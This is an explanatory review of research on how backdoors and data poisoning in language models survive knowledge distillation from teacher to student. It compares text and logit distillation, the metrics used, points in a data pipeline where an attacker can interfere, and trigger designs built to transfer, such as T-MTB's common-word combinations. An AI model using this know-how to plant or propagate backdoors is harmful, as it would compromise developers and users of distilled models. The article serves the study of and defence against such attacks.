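# How backdoors and poisoned behaviours pass from teacher models to student models

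## Distillation, backdoors and the places where poison can enter

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, and it keeps much of the teacher's ability. Language model developers routinely use distillation. For example, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six lightweight models that Alibaba's Qwen team trained with the help of larger models from the same family.

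Distillation can pass backdoors as well as abilities from teacher to student. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular feature appears in the input. A student distilled from a backdoored teacher may inherit the backdoor, be clean, or misbehave in a new way. The outcome depends heavily on how much of the teacher's output is available to the student.

### Two ways to copy a teacher

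Modern distillation goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which compressed large image and speech classifiers into small ones. The probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. A good image model gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot, and those ratios show how the model generalises. Hinton et al. therefore trained the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets, as well as the correct label.

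A network computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so that very small probabilities have more influence on training.

In one of their experiments, the researchers removed every handwritten 3 from the student's training images and then tested the student on 1,010 threes. It recognised 877 of them, and 996 after the researchers tuned a single bias term on the test set. The student had learned to recognise 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. Keeping triggers out of a student's training data may therefore not be enough to keep backdoors out of the student.

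A language model is also a classifier of a kind. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, picks one, and moves on. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, adapted distillation to machine translation and separated two versions of it. In the sequence-level version the teacher translates the training sentences, and the student trains on those translations as if a person had written them. This is text distillation. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the teacher's tokens, where q is the student's probability:

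L(text) = − Σᵢ log q(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The loss is high wherever the student gave a low probability to the token the teacher wrote. Other tokens affect the loss only through the probability they take away from that token.

Logit distillation replaces the single written token with the teacher's whole distribution p. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, summed over positions i and over every token v in the vocabulary:

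L(logit) = Σᵢ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) · log [ p(v | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / q(v | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ]

A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose that an attacker has trained a teacher to refuse requests that contain a trigger, and that the training has also nudged the teacher slightly towards refusal everywhere else. On a harmless request, the teacher and two possible students assign these probabilities to the first word of the answer:

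| First word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Here | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.099 |
| Sorry | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Student A has copied the nudge and student B has not. The teacher writes "Sure" nine times in ten, and the text loss is then −ln 0.90, or about 0.105, for both students, so training on that example does not favour either one. But the KL divergence is zero for student A and about 0.043 for student B, so logit distillation pushes student B towards the teacher's slight tendency to refuse.

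In principle, text would carry the same information if developers sampled the teacher's answer to each prompt often enough, since "Sorry" would appear in about one answer in fifty. Developers rarely sample that much, and if they always take the most probable word, "Sorry" never appears. Kim and Rush kept a single translation for each sentence, and found that the teacher gave it on average only 1.3% of its probability for German and English, and 2.3% for Thai and English. Students trained on these translations still did well, which is why the method caught on.

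The two methods also need different access. Text distillation works with any model that answers queries. Logit distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not expose (*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, 2026), so developers mostly use it on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) calls text distillation black-box and logit distillation grey-box, and adds a white-box variety in which the student also imitates the teacher's internal features. A single project can mix methods, as the Qwen team did when it first trained its small models on teacher responses, then had them write their own answers and aligned their logits with those of a larger model.

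Experiments described as "logit distillation" differ in ways that could matter for a backdoor, including how much of the teacher's distribution the student sees. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, storing the full distribution takes that many numbers for every position in every answer, so developers often store only the k most probable tokens. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) examines cut-offs as low as 15 tokens and cites earlier findings that aggressive truncation produces worse students. A payload token that ranks below the cut-off is left out of the loss.

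The direction of the divergence also matters. The formula above is the forward KL, which pushes the student to put probability wherever the teacher does. The reverse KL swaps p and q and, as *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) explains, mainly penalises a student for putting probability where the teacher puts little. In the toy example, the reverse KL for student B is about 0.018, less than half the forward value, so the pressure to pick up the stray "Sorry" is weaker. The two distributions can be compared on text written by either the teacher or the student, and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) treats this choice as independent of the KL direction.

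Published backdoor experiments use different distillation recipes, and this is one of the first things to check when their results disagree. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, matched the teacher's top 1,000 logits at temperature 1 and used no text loss. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, gave equal weight to the text loss and to a KL term at temperature 2. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, described a loss over the top k tokens with an adjustable balance between matching the teacher's distribution and sharpening the student's confidence.

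### Poison, triggers and payloads

Data poisoning means altering some of a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wishes. The standard recipe for a backdoor, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, formalise it, mixes clean examples (x, y) with poisoned examples (x′, y′), in which x′ contains the trigger and y′ is the behaviour the attacker wants. Training then minimises a weighted sum:

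L(clean: x, y) + λ · L(backdoor: x′, y′)

The clean term keeps the model's behaviour normal on ordinary prompts. The backdoor term trains the model to produce the payload when the trigger appears, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. An attacker who has the model itself can also edit its weights directly, without poisoning any data.

A trigger can be one rare word, several words scattered through a prompt, a stock phrase, or a topic such as a particular company. The payload may be a refusal, compliance with harmful requests, or a slanted opinion. Some poison has no trigger phrase. Chaudhari and colleagues planted biases, such as product advertisements, either across many tasks or within one chosen task. In the single-task case, the type of task acts as the trigger.

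### What the numbers measure

Three rates recur in this literature. The attack success rate and the false trigger rate describe a model:

Attack success rate = triggered prompts that produce the payload ÷ all triggered prompts

False trigger rate = untriggered prompts that produce the payload ÷ all untriggered prompts

*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines the infection rate as the proportion of generated training data that contains the poisoned content. Many papers also report clean accuracy, which *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines as the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. Attackers want clean accuracy to be high because a damaged model attracts attention. Clean accuracy can't replace the false trigger rate, because a model can do well on a multiple-choice exam and still comply with dangerous requests that the exam didn't include.

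A student's attack success rate means little unless it is compared with how often the student gives harmful answers without the trigger. De Muri and colleagues backdoored several teachers so that a trigger would unlock harmful answers, then distilled them on ordinary instructions. A student from the Qwen2.5 family gave harmful answers to 63.3% of prompts with the trigger and 45.3% without it, so the trigger added 18 points. A Mistral student gave harmful answers to 20.7% of prompts with the trigger and 21.1% without it, so the trigger did not raise the rate. The Mistral student's results mostly show weak safety behaviour, which is a real problem but not a backdoor. Some models have that weakness from the start. Li and colleagues tested an unmodified Mistral-7B and recorded an "attack success rate" of 83% with a trigger and 84% without.

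Subtracting the payload rate on normal prompts from the rate on triggered ones can still overstate how specific a backdoor is to its trigger, because the model may be reacting to any strange string. Sumit and colleagues test for this by replacing the trigger with one of six other meaningless strings of the same length. They define selectivity as the payload rate with the real trigger minus the average rate with these controls. Their Qwen teachers, trained with the trigger at random positions, refused 96% of triggered prompts and 2% of unaltered ones, a gap of 94 points. But they also refused 51% of prompts containing a control string, so their selectivity was only 45 points. About half of the 94-point gap was therefore a response to strange strings in general.

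Researchers also disagree about what counts as a success. Mansurov and colleagues first looked for the planted refusal sentence word for word and found it in none of their students' answers. An AI judge (a model that scores or classifies other models' outputs) then labelled as many as 85.5% of one student's triggered answers as refusals, because the student was refusing in its own words. Sumit and colleagues count only the exact wording, because this needs no judgement and because they consider a paraphrased refusal a different behaviour from the one implanted. Exact matching is a fair way to compare a student with its teacher under identical rules, but it is much too strict for deciding whether a student is safe to release, since a paraphrased refusal also leaves the user without help. The judge has been checked only lightly, with its labels agreeing with human ones in 98% of 50 sampled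 cases.

### From seed data to a finished student

Suppose a company wants a small customer-service model but has no large collection of human-written dialogues. Its pipeline might have the six steps below, and an attacker could interfere at any of them.

1. **Seed data.** The company collects a few hundred example exchanges to show a generating model what it wants. An attacker who slips examples in here controls the patterns from which the generator works. The attacker does not write the final dataset, and has to hope that the planted feature survives being imitated thousands of times.

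2. **Queries.** The company expands the seeds into a large set of prompts, or takes prompts from elsewhere. Liang and colleagues list public instruction datasets, real user queries and crowdsourced questions as the usual sources. A clean query contains neither the trigger nor the attacker's topic. An attacker who can contribute prompts can put triggers among them, and a backdoored teacher will then write the payload into the data unprompted by anyone at the company.

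3. **Teacher answers.** Here an attacker may control the teacher's weights or only some of its training data. With the weights, the attacker can train a backdoored model at leisure and upload it to a model-sharing site. De Muri and colleagues add that such an attacker can guess which popular datasets people will use for distillation and design the trigger to suit. The data poisoner has far less power. Chaudhari and colleagues picture a few dishonest contractors among the thousands who write instruction-tuning examples. They add their poison once, do not know the architecture of either model, and have no say in anything that happens later.

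4. **Filtering.** Rules, classifiers or an AI judge discard bad answers. An attacker who has compromised the judge need not touch the teacher: by scoring some acceptable answers above others, the judge can tilt the dataset towards a preference that no single example reveals.

5. **Student training.** The company trains the student on what is left. Many developers skip the earlier steps and download a finished dataset. Whoever published it controls both the prompts and the answers, which is the strongest position for planting a backdoor by data alone, as it requires no backdoored teacher.

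6. **Scoring.** A judge grades the finished student, or a reward model turns its answers into scores for another round of training. An attacker at this point can reward the payload directly. A compromised judge that only grades can do something quieter, and give a backdoored student a clean report.

An attacker who controls one step does not necessarily control the next. An attacker who owns the teacher's weights can make it respond to the trigger almost perfectly and still achieve nothing if no query in step 2 elicits that response. Liang and colleagues make this point about poisoning rates, noting that an attacker who poisons 40% of the teacher's training data gains no extra control over the questions someone else later asks it.

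### Three questions to keep apart

A report that a backdoor "transferred" can mean any of three things. The payload may have appeared in the generated data, which the infection rate measures. The student may have learned to produce the payload, which the attack success rate measures. Or the student's behaviour may still depend on the trigger, which can be established only by comparing its responses to prompts with and without the trigger, and preferably to prompts with control strings as well.

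Any of these can hold without the others. Mansurov and colleagues found that logit distillation can pass on a refusal that appears nowhere in the training text, so an infection rate of zero does not show that a student is clean. A student may also fail to learn a payload that is in its data. In one of the Qwen set-ups that Sumit and colleagues tested, 60 triggered prompts out of 3,000 were too few, but 150 were enough. A student can also learn the payload but lose the trigger. It then misbehaves on ordinary prompts, where users can see it, and the attacker no longer has a secret way to switch the behaviour on.

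A student's backdoor may have come from its training data rather than from the teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained extra students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones. When the trigger was at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well as they did with a teacher. Without such a comparison, an experimenter who finds a trigger working in both teacher and student cannot tell whether the student inherited the backdoor or learned it from poisoned data. A developer who replaces the teacher but reuses the data may train the same backdoor in again.

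## Why most backdoors are lost when a student learns only from the teacher's text

A backdoor makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger, and a student that learns only from text needs examples of that behaviour to learn it. If the developer's prompts never contain the trigger, a well-made backdoored teacher answers them as a normal model would, so the dataset contains no such examples.

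In its strict form, the coverage argument assumes that a clean teacher and a backdoored teacher have the same probability of giving any particular answer to a prompt without the trigger. If no training prompt contains the trigger, both teachers produce datasets with the same distribution. A student trained on one teacher's data is then just as likely to end up with any given behaviour as a student trained on the other's. A bigger dataset or a better student can't change this.

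Both premises of the argument can fail slightly. A few prompts may contain the trigger, and backdoor training usually changes the teacher's answers to prompts without it a little, as in the toy example of the teacher that sometimes says "Sorry".

### How often ordinary prompts touch the attacker's subject

Liang and colleagues checked the first premise on more than 4.3 million prompts from three public datasets. They counted prompts directly related to the attacker's subject, a looser test than searching for an exact trigger. For an attack that makes a model praise Donald Trump, for instance, they looked for prompts that mention him. In Tulu-3, a general instruction dataset with 939,343 prompts, related prompts made up 0.09% of the total for one attack and 0.24% for another. The share was 0.23% in HH-RLHF, an alignment dataset with 160,800 prompts, and 0.00% after rounding in OpenO1, a reasoning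 dataset with 3,201,061 prompts.

The researchers then measured infection rates by fine-tuning 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teachers on data that was 2% poison and having them answer prompts from other parts of the same datasets. Across five kinds of backdoor, each tried with three payloads, the payload appeared in 0.00% to 0.45% of answers. The highest rate came from a teacher that responded to its trigger every time. Rates were similarly low for poison without a trigger, except that a false mathematical fact appeared in 1.10% of answers. Some of these low rates are weak evidence that backdoors get lost, because the attack meant to make the model recommend a particular company worked on at most 5% of test prompts in the teacher itself, which left little to pass on.

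A simple formula turns such shares into counts:

Expected payload examples = N · s · a + N · (1 − s) · f

N is the number of prompts, s the share that contain the trigger, a the teacher's attack success rate and f its false trigger rate. Take a dataset of 52,000 prompts and a teacher that always responds to the trigger:

- With s = 0.24%, the highest share that Liang and colleagues found, about 125 prompts set off the payload. With 0.09%, about 47 do.
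- A share that rounds to 0.00% is below 0.005%, which means fewer than three prompts.
- If the trigger is a meaningless string that turns up once in a million prompts, the expected number is 0.05, and there is about a 5% chance that the dataset contains even one.

Under the second term, a teacher that produces the payload by mistake on 0.5% of ordinary prompts would add 260 payload examples, twice as many as the trigger adds in the first case. None of these examples would contain the trigger, so a student that learned from them would misbehave on ordinary prompts, where its developer has a fair chance of noticing.

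### Six older backdoors

Logits could get around the coverage problem by exposing changes too small to show in the teacher's text. De Muri and colleagues tested this on six Llama 2 models that other researchers had backdoored. Five came from the BackdoorLLM collection, and the sixth was a published model whose makers had poisoned the human feedback in its training data. Each trigger was meant to unlock harmful answers. De Muri and colleagues distilled each teacher into a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using the teacher's logits on prompts from Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset. An AI judge then counted harmful answers to 300 dangerous requests.

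| Backdoor | Teacher, no trigger | Teacher, trigger | Student, no trigger | Student, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 2.7% | 23.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Any one of several triggers | 5.0% | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several triggers together | 5.3% | 36.7% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| A phrase that gives the year | 4.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| Mention of a chosen company | 3.3% | 19.3% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
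| Poisoned human feedback | 12.7% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

No student gave harmful answers to more than 5.7% of triggered prompts. The largest gap between a student's triggered and untriggered rates was 3 percentage points, or nine answers out of 300. Rare triggers therefore failed here even though the students learned from the teacher's probabilities.

Most of these teachers were a weak test, though. The trigger added only 5 points in the second teacher. The last row is the strongest evidence, because that teacher had a powerful backdoor and its student had almost none, but it covers only one teacher.

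De Muri and colleagues attribute the failure to coverage. The trigger tokens appear in about 1% of Alpaca instructions or not at all. Attackers pick rare tokens so that ordinary users don't set off the backdoor by accident, and the same choice keeps the backdoor out of the student. (The researchers went on to design T-MTB, a trigger made of common words, to escape this bind.)

### The same backdoor through text and through logits

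Mansurov and colleagues tested the effect of the training signal in two model families by changing only that signal while keeping the teacher and the data fixed. Qwen3-1.7B taught an unpoisoned copy of itself and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, while Gemma-4B taught an unpoisoned copy of itself and Gemma-2B. They first trained each teacher to refuse requests containing a trigger, using about 1,000 examples, half of them poisoned. Each teacher then refused at least 98.5% of requests containing the trigger.

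The teachers then wrote answers to 3,000 questions from Dolly, a human-written instruction dataset, and 3,000 continuations of lists of numbers. For each dataset, one student trained on the text and another on the teacher's logits for the same text. No student was trained on backdoor examples. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each student refused when the trigger was a T-MTB-style combination of common words.

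| Student | Before distillation | Numbers, text | Numbers, logits | Dolly, text | Dolly, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

With the first trigger, text students never refused more than 3% of triggered prompts, while one logit student refused 85.5%. The researchers repeated the experiment with three rare triggers, a nonsense word and two five-digit numbers. Text students then refused up to 5.5% of triggered prompts, but the original Gemma-4B refused just as many with the same trigger. Averaged over all four triggers, text students refused 1.7% of the time, slightly less than models that had not been distilled (2.2%), while logit students refused 20.5%.

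Mansurov and colleagues also measured how likely each student was to write the planted refusal sentence after a trigger. For Qwen3-1.7B, the typical probability per token rose from 0.7% before distillation to about 11% after training on Dolly text, compared with 35% after logit training. Although 11% is far too low to produce the sentence, the text-trained student had still moved towards the payload. The published figures don't include the students' probabilities on untriggered prompts, so this movement may have nothing to do with the trigger.

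The results for rare triggers also conflict with those of De Muri and colleagues. In Gemma-4B, rare triggers passed through Dolly logits at 41.5% to 46%, although they had failed in all six of the older backdoors. The payloads may explain part of the difference. Chat models already refuse some requests, so it may take little to make them refuse more, whereas the backdoors De Muri and colleagues tested required a student to override its own safety training. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

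The students may instead have learned to distrust odd strings in general. In 14 of 60 refusals from the Qwen3-1.7B logit students, the student gave the trigger as the reason, for example by calling it invalid syntax or a mistyped year. Mansurov and colleagues did not try other meaningless strings, so their results can't show how specific the inherited backdoors were.

### Why broad properties get through

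Text distillation did pass on the benefit of a teacher's exam training. Mansurov and colleagues trained another set of teachers on multiple-choice science exams and distilled them in the same four ways, on data that contained no exam questions. Qwen3-0.6B's score on the ARC-Challenge exam rose from 50.0% to 57.3% after training on the teacher's Dolly answers, and to 56.3% after training on only its lists of numbers. With a teacher that had not trained on the exam, the same student scored 49.2% with the Dolly answers and 47.4% with the numbers. The teacher's exam training therefore raised the student's score by 8 to 9 points through text alone.

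The other benchmark results are less convincing. Every text student gained on GPQA, a harder exam, but the test has only 198 questions. Students of the exam-trained teacher beat students of an ordinary one by 1.5 points, or three questions, when they learned from number lists, and by 5 points when they learned from Dolly text. The Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC, which Mansurov and colleagues attribute to high starting scores. Another, simpler reason is that the Gemma teacher had no new exam skill to pass on, since it scored 88.6% after its exam training, just below the unmodified model's 89.4%. Most of these figures also come from a single training run.

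Why would exam skill survive in a list of numbers when a backdoor doesn't? Research on subliminal learning offers an answer. In subliminal learning a student picks up a teacher's trait, such as a fondness for owls, from text that has nothing to do with the trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love a particular animal has roughly the same effect inside the teacher whatever the prompt. It adds a nearly constant vector to the model's internal activations, h. They estimated the vector by averaging over prompts x:

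v = average of [ h(trait instruction + x) − h(neutral instruction + x) ]

The vector v is present on every prompt, so it slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists can fit them better by acquiring a similar vector, which also gives it the teacher's preference for the animal. When Blank and colleagues removed v from the teacher while it was writing, the student picked up almost none of that preference. They also compared 16 animals. For four of them, adding the vector to the original model never made it favour the animal, and the student didn't acquire any of those four preferences.

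The traces are concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares how probable each token of a teacher's output is with and without the trait. Five tokens per sequence accounted for about 71% of the total difference for a tendency to give malicious answers, and 67% for a love of owls. Earlier experiments showed that students still acquire the trait if they train only on the tokens where teachers with different biases would disagree, and acquire less of it if those tokens are hidden.

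A teacher with an ideal backdoor behaves like a clean model until the trigger appears, so the clean data it generates contains no tokens that carry the backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues use this to explain why exam knowledge and refusals transfer differently. Training on an exam shifts the teacher's probabilities at many positions in unrelated text, while a dormant backdoor shifts them at few or none.

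Real backdoors also affect a teacher's outputs when the trigger is absent, and with enough data a student can learn the backdoor from that effect. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The students saw only number lists, which contained no names or French. After logit distillation on 90,000 lists, three students had learned both the behaviour and its trigger. They answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names, and never on prompts with male names or no name.

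The researchers then trained students on text alone. One student, trained on 4.5 million lists, answered in French on 17.0% of prompts with female names at one checkpoint and 8.5% at the last. Again, it never answered in French without such a name. The backdoor first appeared after about 3.4 million examples, 65 times the size of the 52,000-prompt dataset above.

This result shows that clean text does not always remove a backdoor, but it took favourable conditions. Teacher and student started from the same model, and the researchers updated only a small set of added weights. In the logit experiments, changing which layers received those weights cut the French answers to 1% or less. The teacher in the text experiment was also especially suited to passing on its backdoor, which came from a single vector that the researchers added to the model's activations on every prompt. The change inside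 the model was therefore constant, even though the visible behaviour was conditional, and Blank and colleagues found that students could learn this kind of change from unrelated text.

### When triggers do appear in the student's prompts

So far the students' prompts have contained few triggers or none. Sumit and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker slips some triggered prompts into the developer's collection. They used teacher–student pairs from three model families: Qwen2.5 (3 billion and 0.5 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion and 1 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion and 1 billion). Each student trained on 3,000 prompts, of which 150, or 5%, contained a rare string that made the teacher refuse. The string appeared at a random place in the prompt in one arm of the experiment and at the end in the other. With three backdoored teachers per family, each arm had nine teacher–student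 pairs.

The students trained without a teacher show how much of the backdoor a model can learn from the data alone. Selectivity in the table is a model's refusal rate after the real trigger minus its refusal rate after control strings, in percentage points.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 45 | −3 | −1 |
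| Llama, random | 61 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma, random | 86 | 54 | 10 |
| Qwen, end | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama, end | 29 | 91 | 89 |
| Gemma, end | 87 | 81 | 77 |

When the trigger was at a random place in the prompt, all nine students were less selective than their teachers, for different reasons. The Qwen students refused only 16% of triggered prompts, no more than with other strings, so the backdoor had mostly failed to transfer. The Gemma students kept the backdoor and refused 79% of triggered prompts, but they were also more likely than their teachers to refuse after a wrong string.

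A trigger at the end of the prompt was much easier to learn, and for Llama and Gemma this was true even without a teacher. The three Llama teachers had selectivities between 9 and 61, but their students all reached about 91. The students evidently used the 150 examples to learn a sharper distinction between the trigger and other strings, rather than copying their teachers' distinction.

In Qwen, by contrast, the student trained without a teacher refused only about 10% of prompts with the trigger at the end, while the student trained with full distillation refused 95%. To see which part of the teacher had helped, Sumit and colleagues trained another student on the teacher's text without its logits. This student refused 62%. Its selectivity was 40, which closed about three-quarters of the selectivity gap between the other two students. In the Llama random arm, the teacher's text closed about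 half of the gap.

The triggered examples were identical with and without the teacher: the same prompts, followed by the same refusal. Only the 2,850 clean answers differed, coming from the teacher in one dataset and from people in the other. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a related model's prose is easier for a student to learn than human prose, which leaves the student more capacity for the few poisoned examples. The student's average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's answers and 1.9 to 2.1 on human ones. If this explanation is right, a clean teacher's answers might have helped the Qwen student learn the poison just as well. They did not test this, so the result does not show whether the backdoor travelled through the teacher's text.

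The data also determined where in the prompt the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end still refused 44%, 84% and 89% of prompts when the researchers moved it inside the instruction. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of those prompts, but 85% to 88% when the trigger was at the end. Gemma students trained without a teacher had the same restriction. A developer who tested the trigger only inside the instruction would have concluded that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

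Sumit and colleagues also trained students on prompts without any triggers. These students' selectivity was within half a point of zero in every family, even though they learned from logits as well as text. This agrees with De Muri and colleagues' findings, but it does not settle the conflict between De Muri and colleagues and Mansurov and colleagues, because the latter's students would also have scored zero under Sumit and colleagues' exact-wording rule.

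When the number of triggered prompts increased from 60 to 150, the share of prompts ending with the trigger that Qwen students refused rose from 7% to 95%. Doubling the number again added only 3 points. Because every dataset was the same size, the experiment can't show whether the number of triggered prompts or their proportion of the data made the difference. Sumit and colleagues cite earlier poisoning research in which the number mattered more. If that holds for distillation, the 125 topic-related prompts in the 52,000-prompt example might be enough for a student to learn from, even at only 0.24% of the data. A backdoor tied to a popular subject might then survive text distillation without the attacker's help, while one tied to a rare string would usually need someone to plant the string among the prompts.

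## Triggers designed to survive the matching of probabilities

The six older backdoors that disappeared in distillation were not designed to survive it. An attacker who expects distillation can choose a trigger or training method that slightly changes the teacher's probabilities on ordinary inputs. A student that matches those probabilities then learns part of the backdoor from clean data.

### Rehearsing the distillation

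The idea began with image classifiers in 2021, when Ge and colleagues introduced the Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attack (ADBA). The attacker distils a stand-in student while training the teacher, and adjusts the trigger, a pattern of pixels, until the stand-in also puts triggered images in the class the attacker wants. The backdoor has therefore survived a simulated distillation before a victim downloads the teacher. De Muri and colleagues point out that the method assumes the attacker knows exactly which data the real student will train on.

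*INK* (2023) uses a statistical feature of the image as the trigger instead of an added pattern. Ordinary images already vary in such features, so the clean data used to train a student can contain the trigger. The trigger also differs from image to image, which defeats defences that search for one fixed pattern.

Text triggers are harder to optimise than image triggers, because an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* with ATBA, an attack on language models that classify text, such as by sorting reviews into positive and negative. ATBA collects words that appear only in training examples of the attacker's target class and drops the most obvious ones. It then swaps words in and out of the trigger, using the stand-in student's gradients to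 predict which swap will help most. Across five tasks and nine students, the trigger worked on 60% to 99.8% of inputs. On customer reviews, traditional triggers that always worked in the teacher worked less than 20% of the time in its students.

Some of ATBA's success may not depend on the teacher's backdoor. Cheng and colleagues report that the trigger still works when the teacher is clean, presumably because words typical of positive reviews make any sentiment classifier more likely to label a text positive. Researchers call an input that fools an untampered model an adversarial example. The same doubt applies to some of the image attacks.

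### Common words in a rare combination

T-MTB (Transferable Multi-Token Backdoor), which De Muri and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, targets models that write free text and needs no stand-in student. The attacker guesses which public prompts a developer will use for distillation and builds a trigger from words that are common in those prompts but rarely occur together. For Alpaca, a set of 52,000 prompts, the researchers chose three everyday instruction words. Each appears roughly 3,800 to 5,400 times, but only 128 prompts contain all three.

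To plant the backdoor, the researchers insert the three words at random positions in a set of prompts and pair those prompts with the payload. They mix in normal prompts with normal answers, but first remove any that contain even one of the trigger words. This step probably matters a great deal, because the backdoor training data then has no examples of a trigger word followed by a normal answer, so little in it trains the teacher to respond normally to a single trigger word.

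To see why that helps the attacker, suppose the payload is to answer in French. The teacher normally has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, and each trigger word multiplies the odds by 250.

| Trigger words in the prompt | Chance of a French answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% |
| One | 0.025% |
| Two | 5.9% |
| Three | 94% |

If 13,000 prompts each contained one trigger word, the teacher would answer about three of them in French. A developer could easily miss those answers, and a student would learn little from them. But the logits would show the 250-fold increase on all 13,000 prompts. A student that learned each word's effect separately would have learned the whole trigger, because the effects multiply when the words appear together.

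Real effects may not multiply so neatly, but De Muri and colleagues found evidence for the general idea by varying the student's prompts. They started with only the Alpaca prompts that contained no trigger words, then gradually added back the others. The full trigger worked more often as the student saw more prompts with at least one trigger word. Most of the effect came from prompts with exactly one of the words, which are by far the most numerous. They also compared six ways of choosing the words. None was best for every dataset, but frequent words generally transferred better than rare ones, most clearly when the payload was French.

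The 128 Alpaca prompts that contain the whole trigger complicate this account. The French-speaking teacher answered 92.1% of triggered prompts in French, so it may have answered more than 100 of these in French. A student could learn the backdoor directly from that many answers, since 150 triggered prompts were enough in one set-up that Sumit and colleagues tested. The triggers chosen for two other datasets, ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca, are better evidence. No prompt in those datasets contains all the words of the trigger, yet the backdoors still transferred strongly when the student trained on the dataset the attacker had expected.

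Mansurov and colleagues found that rare triggers also passed through logits in one of their models, so a trigger doesn't have to use common words to transfer.

### What the students do without the trigger

In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 teacher trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 student. De Muri and colleagues tried two payloads, complying with dangerous requests and answering in French. The teacher with the first payload gave harmful answers to 99.0% of dangerous requests when the Alpaca trigger was present and 3.1% when it was absent. A developer would have seen little wrong with this teacher, which scored 66% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 68% for the original model.

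The table shows the results for students trained on four sets of prompts, although the attacker had planned only for Alpaca. The second column gives the average number of times the trigger words occur per prompt. The third gives the rate of harmful answers for a student of a clean teacher.

| Student's prompts | Trigger words per 100 prompts | Harmful, clean teacher | Harmful, no trigger | Harmful, trigger | French, no trigger | French, trigger |
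|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general) | 27 | 10.0% | 1.9% | 23.9% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 33 | 9.0% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 1.9% | 50.2% |
| ShareGPT (user conversations) | 11 | 9.0% | 2.2% | 7.8% | 3.5% | 13.4% |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 (mathematics) | 9 | 20.0% | 15.8% | 24.0% | 0.2% | 10.6% |

The French backdoor clearly transferred. Students of a clean teacher never answered in French, so almost any French must come from the backdoored teacher. The backdoor also succeeded much more often on the two datasets where the trigger words were common. If an attacker had planned for Alpaca and the developer had chosen CodeAlpaca, the backdoor would still have worked on half of the triggered prompts, because both datasets use the same everyday instruction words. A trigger made of mathematical terms transferred poorly to other subjects.

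The results for harmful answers are harder to interpret. On Alpaca, the trigger raised the rate of harmful answers by 22 points, to more than twice that of a clean teacher's student. On CodeAlpaca and ShareGPT it added only 6 or 7 points, and even with the trigger these students were no more harmful than students of a clean teacher. The backdoored teacher had trained on many refusals, which probably made its students safer than usual without the trigger, so on these two datasets the trigger mainly removed that extra safety.

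An attacker can also design a trigger for several datasets at once. When De Muri and colleagues drew trigger words from Alpaca, ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca together, the ShareGPT student gave harmful answers to 59.9% of requests with the trigger and 6.4% of those without it. But the Alpaca student's rate with the trigger fell from 23.9% to 16.9%. These tests inserted every word in the pool into the prompt, so the ShareGPT student's trigger was both longer and better suited to its data, and the two effects are hard to separate.

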